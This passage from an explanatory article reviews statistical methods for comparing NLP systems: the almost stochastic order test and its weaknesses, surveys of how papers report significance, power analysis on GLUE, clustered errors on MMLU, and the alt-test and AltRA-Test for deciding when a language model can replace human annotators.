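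ASO found a winner in 100% of the comparisons, but the test can also end without one. Dror and colleagues say that ε_min for A over B and ε_min for B over A always add up to 1, so one method must win unless both values are exactly 0.5. They credit the proof to del Barrio and colleagues, but their own formula contradicts the claim. The two violation ratios add up to 1, but the test adds a positive margin to each whenever α is below 0.5, so the two values of ε_min add up to more than 1. If the ratios are close enough to 0.5, both values exceed 0.5 and the test finds no winner, as in the four-run example. In the three comparisons the paper describes in detail, each method has between 41 and 3,898 scores. Margins shrink as the number of scores grows, which may be why ASO always found a winner.

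Picking a winner in all 510 comparisons does not demonstrate statistical power. Tossing a coin would also produce a winner each time, and nobody knows which of these pairs really differed.

### False positives and false negatives

Because the 510 comparisons have no known right answers, Dror and colleagues also ran experiments on altered data. To look for false positives, they compared each of 255 sets of scores with a copy of itself plus a little random noise, 100 times per set. The average ε was 0.502, and 95% of the values lay between 0.396 and 0.631. They conclude that if researchers declare a winner only when ε is below 0.4 or above 0.6, the false positive rate will be under 5%. The rate is in fact at least 5%, because the 5% of values outside the range 0.396 to 0.631 are also outside the range 0.4 to 0.6. The rule based on means and deviations produced a winner in 50% of these comparisons,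 about what one would expect if each statistic pointed to a side at random.

They also split each set of scores into random halves and compared the halves. The average ε was 0.5, which they take as evidence that ASO avoids false positives. But swapping the halves turns a ratio of 0.1 into 0.9, and both arrangements are equally likely, so the ratio averages 0.5 however widely it varies. A test that gave 0 half the time and 1 the other half would have the same average and would always be wrong.

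To measure false negatives, they lowered a random quarter of the scores very slightly and raised the rest in the same way, so that the altered version was usually better. The average ε in its favour was 0.134, and over 99% of values were below 0.4. The rule based on means and deviations detected the improvement in 87.4% of cases. They report a false negative rate of 100% for strict order, but here they counted it as successful only if ε was exactly 0, whereas earlier they had used the U test.

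Comparing scores with altered copies of themselves does not reproduce the situation ASO is designed for. The theorem behind ASO assumes independent samples from two different distributions with bounded ranges. Two separate sets of training runs differ far more than a set of scores and its copy do. When two methods are identical, the case that matters most for false positives, the true violation ratio is 0/0 and the theorem does not apply.

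### Error rates with few runs

In *deep-significance*, Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2022) tested ASO on independent samples of realistic size. In the table, a false win is a result in favor of A when both sets of scores came from the same normal distribution. A miss is the lack of such a result when A's mean was higher by a third of a standard deviation.

| Test and threshold | False wins, 5 runs each | Misses, 5 runs each | False wins, 20 runs each | Misses, 20 runs each |
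|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASO, 0.5 | 21.6% | 65.0% | 17.0% | 44.4% |
| ASO, 0.2 | 6.0% | 87.0% | 2.8% | 84.8% |
| t-test, 0.05 | 4.8% | 88.3% | 4.6% | 73.2% |
| t-test, 0.20 | 21.2% | 62.3% | 18.1% | 40.6% |

At the threshold of 0.5, ASO is far too lenient for small experiments. If a researcher compared two identical methods with five runs each, tested both directions, and reported whichever method won, they would report a winner about 43% of the time and find no winner in the remaining cases.

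Ulmer and colleagues recommend a threshold of 0.2 for ASO as an acceptable balance between the two kinds of error. At this threshold, its false positive rate is close to or below 5%, but with 20 runs it misses 84.8% of real differences, compared with 73.2% for a t-test at 0.05. Part of this gap comes from ASO's lower false positive rate. When the two tests have similar false positive rates, as in the first and last rows, the t-test misses slightly fewer differences.

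Normal data suit the t-test, and ASO is meant for distributions of unknown shape, but the result was worse for ASO on a mixture of two normal distributions. With 20 runs each and the threshold of 0.2, ASO again missed 84.8% of real differences, while a permutation test at 0.05 missed 20.4% and had a false win rate of 4.8%. ASO had no false wins there, so it was much more cautious, but these experiments don't support the claim that it is unusually powerful.

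The paper's accompanying Python package, also called deep-significance, made the test easy to use. It runs ASO, bootstrap and permutation tests, applies the Bonferroni correction when there are several models, and helps researchers judge whether they have enough runs. Dror answered questions about the method, gave feedback on the code and documentation, and supplied plots for the paper. Ulmer and colleagues advise using a parametric test if the distribution's shape is known, and ASO if it is unusual or unknown.

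### Later uses and language models

Later users have not always adopted the stricter threshold. *NeuralSolver* (2024), a paper on networks that learn to solve problems larger than those in their training data, applies ASO to scores from different random seeds. It treats any ε_min below 0.5 as a sign of superiority, though with less confidence. *Generalized Attention Flow* (2025), a paper on tracing a language model's output back to the words in its input, also allows thresholds up to 0.5. It states the null hypothesis as ε_min ≥ τ, where τ is the threshold. The hypothesis should instead concern the unknown violation ratio of the two populations, because ε_min is calculated from the sample.

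In *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023), Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues adapted the approach to models that are too expensive to train repeatedly. The scores vary across prompts and sampled answers, not training runs, so the results apply to particular models and not to the methods that produced them. They also added a test of second-order dominance, which compares the average of the worst 5% of scores, the worst 10%, and so on up to the whole set, and so suits users who care most about bad outcomes. In the four-run example, B has the higher total for the lowest one, two and three scores, and A leads only on the total of all four, by 338 to 337.

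In one experiment, Nitsure and colleagues measured the toxicity of about 200,000 completions from each of five models. MosaicML's MPT 30B ranked least toxic and Llama 2 70B most toxic, and within the Llama 2 family toxicity rose with model size. In another experiment, they ranked 12 models on how well they followed instructions. Flan-T5 ranked near last under the dominance tests but sixth by average win rate, which measures how often a model wins without accounting for how badly it loses.

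The violation ratio can also give inconsistent results when it is used to rank several models. Müller and Wiesel (2026), in *Almost stochastic dominance via optimal transport*, construct three distributions, X, Y and Z, for which the ratio is 1/11 for Y over X, 1/11 for Z over Y, and 1/6 for Z over X. With a threshold of 0.1, Z beats Y and Y beats X, but Z does not beat X. This again happens because the ratio squares the differences between distributions. At the bottom of the scale, Y is one point behind X and Z is one point behind Y, so Z is two points behind X, and a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap.

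Nitsure and colleagues avoid thresholds by averaging each model's violation ratio against all the others and ranking the averages. *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) extends the test to language models scored on several measures at once, accounting for how the measures depend on each other. Müller and Wiesel point out that a fixed threshold on the ratio in this paper has the same problem with rankings. They propose an alternative that keeps rankings consistent at any fixed threshold. For a single measure, it uses plain differences instead of squared ones, and at its loosest setting it only compares the means.

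## What NLP papers reported in 2017, and how practice has changed since

For their 2018 guide, Dror and colleagues also checked how often NLP researchers tested for statistical significance. They reviewed the 196 long papers from the 2017 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and the 37 papers in that year's volume of TACL, the association's journal. Most of these papers compared methods in experiments.

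| | ACL 2017 | TACL 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental papers | 180 | 33 |
| Reported a significance test | 63 (35%) | 18 (55%) |
| Reported a test without naming it | 21 | 3 |
| Named a test, but a wrong one | 6 | 0 |
| Used several datasets | 110 | 19 |
| Corrected for several datasets | 3 | 4 |

At most 36 of the 180 ACL papers (20%) named a test that the guide accepts, compared with 15 of 33 in TACL (45%). Dror and colleagues suggest that TACL's reviewing is stricter.

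They counted a test as wrong if it was a t-test on a measure that is not an average, a t-test on a classification task, or a bootstrap on a small test set. The t-test was the most common choice at ACL (17 of the 42 papers that named a test), and F-scores, which are not averages, were the most common measure. Six errors is not many given how common both were, and some of the six may not be errors, since the guide and its annex are inconsistent about t-tests for accuracy.

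The figure of 3 out of 110 is also easy to misread, because most of those papers probably had no p-values to correct. If researchers with several datasets tested significance as often as everyone else, about 39 of the 110 papers contained tests, and the 3 that made corrections would still be under 10% of those.

Dror and colleagues also complain that many researchers write "significant" when they mean large or important. Readers also disagree about what the word means. When Sadeqi Azer and colleagues asked NLP researchers what they expect from an abstract that reports a significant improvement, 82% expected a hypothesis test and 57% expected a notable gain. Sadeqi Azer and colleagues advise writing "statistical" or "practical" in front of the word.

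### Alternatives to the p-value

Sadeqi Azer and colleagues found that, of 439 papers at ACL 2018, 73 used p-values, 6 used confidence intervals and none used Bayesian methods. Their count includes papers without experiments, so the 17% share with p-values does not show a decline from the 2017 figure for significance tests, which was about twice as high.

They disagree mildly with the 2018 guide, and Dror commented on an early draft of their paper. They argue that researchers should first decide what they want to claim, and that a p-value often does not support that claim. To show this, they apply four methods to the two question-answering systems described earlier.

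Besides the Bayesian 95% range of 0.9 to 6.1 points for the gap, they report a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 5.7. The confidence interval is narrower because they multiplied the standard error by 1.645, which gives a 90% interval. With the usual 1.96, it is also 0.9 to 6.1. The numbers agree because the test set is large and their prior, the distribution that expresses beliefs before seeing the data, treats all accuracies as equally likely. The Bayesian advantage here is in interpretation, since only the Bayesian range lets a researcher state a probability for the gap itself.

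Their rule for using that range is stricter than it appears. They decline to claim a one-point advantage because the range starts just below one point, even though they put the probability of a gap under one point at 0.027.

The fourth method, the Bayes factor, measures how far the data shift the odds between two hypotheses. Here it is about 1.4 in favour of a gap *smaller* than one point, so the data hardly shift the odds, despite the low p-value. This result is due to the prior. Two accuracies drawn at random between 0% and 100% differ by 33 points on average, so the hypothesis of a gap of at least one point mostly predicts enormous gaps, which the data contradict. With a prior under which gaps of around five points are typical (a normal distribution with that standard deviation), the factor becomes roughly 5 to 1 in favour of a gap of at least one point. Sadeqi Azer and colleagues warn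 that Bayes factors are highly sensitive to the prior, and suggest reporting results for several priors.

They also object that p-values depend on when the researcher planned to stop collecting data. Someone who keeps adding experiments until p falls below 0.05 will find false improvements far more often than 5% of the time. They do not recommend any one of the four methods over the others.

### Experiments that are too small

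Even a correctly chosen significance test is of little use if the test set is too small to reveal a realistic improvement. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* examines this problem for GLUE, then a standard benchmark of language-understanding tasks. It collects the gains that researchers claimed over earlier models in 14 papers, and estimates the smallest gain over the best model of May 2020 that each test set would detect with 80% power. The table gives some of the results in percentage points.

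| Test set | Items | Smallest detectable gain | Average claimed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.55 | 1.31 |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

On the three smallest sets, the average claimed gain was well below what the test set could reliably detect. Most of the 14 papers contained no significance test on the test data. Only an estimated 46% of the comparisons had adequate power, and an estimated 51% or so would have been significant. The paper recommends enlarging MRPC and SST-2 or retiring them. For machine translation, it estimates that a typical test set of 2,000 sentences has about 75% power to detect a difference of one BLEU point.

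Experiments with human raters had more serious problems. In 41 papers from a major 2019 conference, 69% of comparisons used 100 items or fewer, and the most common design had three ratings per item. If raters vary as much as they did in most of the large datasets the paper examined, an experiment with 100 items and three ratings each can reliably detect only differences of about a fifth of the rating scale or more. For 34% of the experiments, researchers did not report the number of ratings per item, so nobody could calculate the statistical power afterwards.

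### Effect sizes and confidence intervals

Zhu, Mak and colleagues (2020) built *NLPStatTest*, a tool that takes users through a whole comparison of two systems. Users can first calculate how large a test set they need. The program then checks the distribution of the score differences, recommends tests, and estimates effect size and power. The paper used it to compare the BLEU scores of 16 Chinese-to-English translation systems from a 2017 competition. The 120 pairwise comparisons gave a pattern similar to the official one from human ratings.

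One of the tool's measures of effect size is Cohen's d, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. It can mislead in NLP because it depends on how the researcher groups the sentences. Zhu and colleagues scored translations in groups of 15. If the sentences are independent, averaging over 15 of them divides the standard deviation by √15, so d becomes almost four times as large even though the systems haven't changed. A plain difference in BLEU or accuracy doesn't have this problem.

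The tool can also estimate power after the experiment by resampling the observed scores. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* advises against a similar practice. Power calculated from the observed difference is largely determined by the p-value. For example, a result at p = 0.05 gives an estimated power of about 50%, whatever the true difference is.

Bestgen (2022), in *Please, Don't Forget the Difference and the Confidence Interval*, proposes reporting a bootstrap confidence interval for the difference between two systems, and points out that the term does not appear in the 2020 book by Dror, Peled-Cohen and colleagues. A 95% interval that excludes zero corresponds to a significant result at α = 0.05, but the interval also shows how large the difference might be. In a comparison of two systems that detect sentiment in laptop reviews, the observed difference was almost 5 points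 and the interval ran from 1.3 to about 8, which is good evidence of a difference but leaves its practical value uncertain.

Bestgen's other example shows how unstable the result of a significance test can be. He removed components one at a time from a system that estimates how much joy a tweet expresses, and repeated the cross-validation 20 times with different random seeds. In three of the six comparisons between versions, 3 to 7 of the 20 repetitions produced a significant difference, so a researcher who ran only one could have reached either conclusion. The intervals were more consistent. Their lower limit never exceeded 0.007 on the correlation scale, so no repetition provided good evidence of a difference large enough to matter.

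He also argues that intervals need no correction for multiple comparisons because they are not tests. That is true for a reader interested in one particular pair, but a reader who searches many intervals for the most impressive one has the same problem as a researcher who counts wins across datasets.

### One model on many benchmarks

Developers usually test one finished language model on many benchmarks. Its output is normally partly random, so it can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next.

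Repeated attempts at one question create dependent data, as do several questions about one passage. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, cites a 2024 methods note by Evan Miller, which found that accounting for such clusters can make standard errors more than three times as large. Tripling the standard error has the same effect as cutting the number of questions to a ninth. The 2018 guide had left dependence between test items as an open problem. Clustering addresses the cases where researchers know which items belong together. The Python library evalci does this by resampling whole clusters instead of single items.

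Chandrahas describes a bare accuracy figure per model as still the dominant practice in July 2026, though he gives no count. As a demonstration, he reanalysed the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. He compared all 36 pairs with Holm's correction. Of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, three were not significant:

- GPT-3.5 Turbo over Llama 3 8B, by 1.3 points
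- Llama 3 70B over Nemotron-4 340B, by 1.0 point
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet over GPT-4o, by 0.8 points

All three gaps had an adjusted p-value of 0.065. This result is fragile because only total scores were public, so Chandrahas had to treat the models as if they had answered different questions. He notes that a paired test could find fewer non-significant gaps but not more. If the correlation between two models' right and wrong answers were only 0.1, the adjusted p-values for all three gaps would be below 0.05, according to a normal approximation. The real correlation is probably higher, since some questions are harder for every model. The example therefore supports publishing models' answers to individual questions more strongly than it supports the claim that a third of the ranking is noise.

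### When a language model may replace human annotators

Researchers now also use language models to label data and to grade the output of other systems. The evaluation then depends on a model's judgement, and a significance test on the resulting scores cannot show whether that judgement is good. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposed a way to decide when it is justified to replace human annotators with a model. This method, called the alt-test, needs at least three human annotators.

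1. The annotators and the model label the same random sample, which Calderon and colleagues say can be as small as 50 to 100 items.
2. The researcher leaves out one annotator and measures, for each item, how well that person and the model each agree with the remaining annotators. For categories, this is the share of them who chose the same label.
3. The researcher calculates ρ_f, the share of items on which the model agrees at least as well as the person, and ρ_h, the share on which the person agrees at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
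4. A t-test checks the null hypothesis ρ_f ≤ ρ_h − ε, where ε is an allowance for the cost of human work. If it is rejected, the model beats that annotator.
5. After repeating this for every annotator, the researcher applies the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which keeps the expected share of false wins among all wins to at most 5%.
6. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

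The result depends heavily on the allowance, ε. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowd-workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs more. Suppose that, out of 100 items, the model agrees better with the other annotators on 12, an expert does on 18, and they tie on 70. Then ρ_f is 0.82 and ρ_h is 0.88. With ε = 0.2, the p-value is about 0.006 and the model counts as beating the expert, although the expert did better on more items. With ε = 0.1, the p-value is about 0.23 and it does not. A pass therefore means that the model is not worse than the humans by more than the allowance, which is largest for experts.

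Calderon and colleagues' choice of test also conflicts with the 2018 survey, which counted t-tests on categorical observations as mistakes. They apply a t-test to the differences in step 4, which can only be −1, 0 or 1. The t-test is usually a reasonable approximation with at least 30 items, the minimum they set for it, which supports the view that the survey's criterion was too strict.

They tried the test on ten datasets with six models from 2024: two versions each of Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4o, plus Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, which could not process images. The table gives the results for prompts with plain instructions and no examples.

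| Dataset and task | Annotators | ε | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAX, how two words are related | 8 crowd-workers | 0.1 | 2 of 6 |
| LGBTeen, emotional support in chatbot replies | 4 experts | 0.2 | 2 of 6 |
| MT-Bench, which of two chatbots did better | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
| Framing, questions about climate articles | 4 skilled | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
| CEBaB-A, sentiment in restaurant reviews | 10 crowd-workers | 0.1 | 5 of 6 |
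| SummEval, quality of summaries | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
| 10k Prompts, quality of prompts | 13 skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
| CEBaB-S, star ratings of restaurants | 10 crowd-workers | 0.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Lesion, features of skin lesions | 6 skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
| KiloGram, descriptions of abstract shapes | 50 crowd-workers | 0.1 | 1 of 4 |

That is 25 passes out of 56. With four worked examples in the prompt, some models also passed on SummEval, which left MT-Bench as the only dataset where none did. Success also varied within datasets. On the skin images, all the models passed on colour features but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

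A model may fail the test on a sample of 100 items because the test has low power, rather than because the model is poor. Calderon and colleagues repeated the test on five of the datasets, using random subsets of three annotators and 100 items. For the Gemini and GPT models with plain prompts, 6 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset had passed on the full data. On the subsets, only one had an average winning rate of at least half. GPT-4o-mini's rate on LGBTeen fell from 75% to 10%.

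### Uses of the alt-test and a successor

Other researchers soon adopted the alt-test. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, uses it as the main criterion for deciding whether a model can replace a human grader. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a paper on scoring student answers, tested about 56 combinations of model and prompt for each of 103 grading criteria, 5,787 in total. At least one combination passed for 90 of the criteria, but only 42% of all combinations passed. The alt-test corrects for the number of annotators but not for the number of models tried, so choosing the best of 56 combinations brings back the multiple comparisons problem.

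The test works poorly when each person labels only a few items. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had 288 annotators rate 10 pairs each, too few for a separate test of each annotator to detect much. Instead of the winning rate, it reported the average of ρ_f over all annotators, a measure Calderon and colleagues had proposed for comparing models.

In November 2026, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), including Reichart and Calderon, presented a version of the alt-test for such data in *AltRA-Test*. They overstate the original test's restriction when they write that it requires the same annotators to label every item. The 2025 paper's formulas allow for missing labels, and on KiloGram each person labelled an average of 144 of the 993 items. The original test does need enough items per person and a record of who labelled what.

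The new test needs neither. In each of many rounds, the researcher resamples the items, draws three human labels for each, and replaces one of them with the model's. The researcher then compares the agreement within the mixed panels, R_m, with that within the all-human panels, R_h. Both use Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. The model passes if

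R_m − R_h + 0.1 × (1 − R_h)

is above zero in at least about 95% of rounds. If human agreement is 0.6, for example, the model may lower it by up to 0.04.

Omar and colleagues simulated annotators with known error rates. With 200 items, the test accepted 98% of models that were more accurate than the humans and under 5% of those that were less accurate. At equal rates of false acceptance, it accepted more of the more accurate models than the alt-test did. However, the simulated noise levels were 10 percentage points apart, so the simulation included no models only slightly worse than the humans, which the allowance makes the test most likely to accept wrongly.

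They then tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs (35%) passed. This rose to 95 (47%) with the best of up to five prompting methods for each pair. Every model passed on restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness, where human agreement was 0.90 and fell to 0.61 with even the best model.

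One set of photographs had independent correct labels, which allowed a direct check. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as a typical human, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. Most datasets have no such labels, and neither test can detect errors that the model shares with its human annotators.

Passing the test also means little when the humans hardly agree with each other, because the allowance grows with their disagreement. In the simulations, a model that answered at random could pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where agreement is at least 0.2. Agreement is below 0.2 in several of their own datasets, most of which record people's preferences between generated images, videos or voices.

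Pooling the annotators can also hide disagreement between groups. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed the test when compared with all the annotators together. When Omar and colleagues ran the test separately for 13 demographic groups, only one of the four passed in every group, and the other three failed among Latinx annotators.
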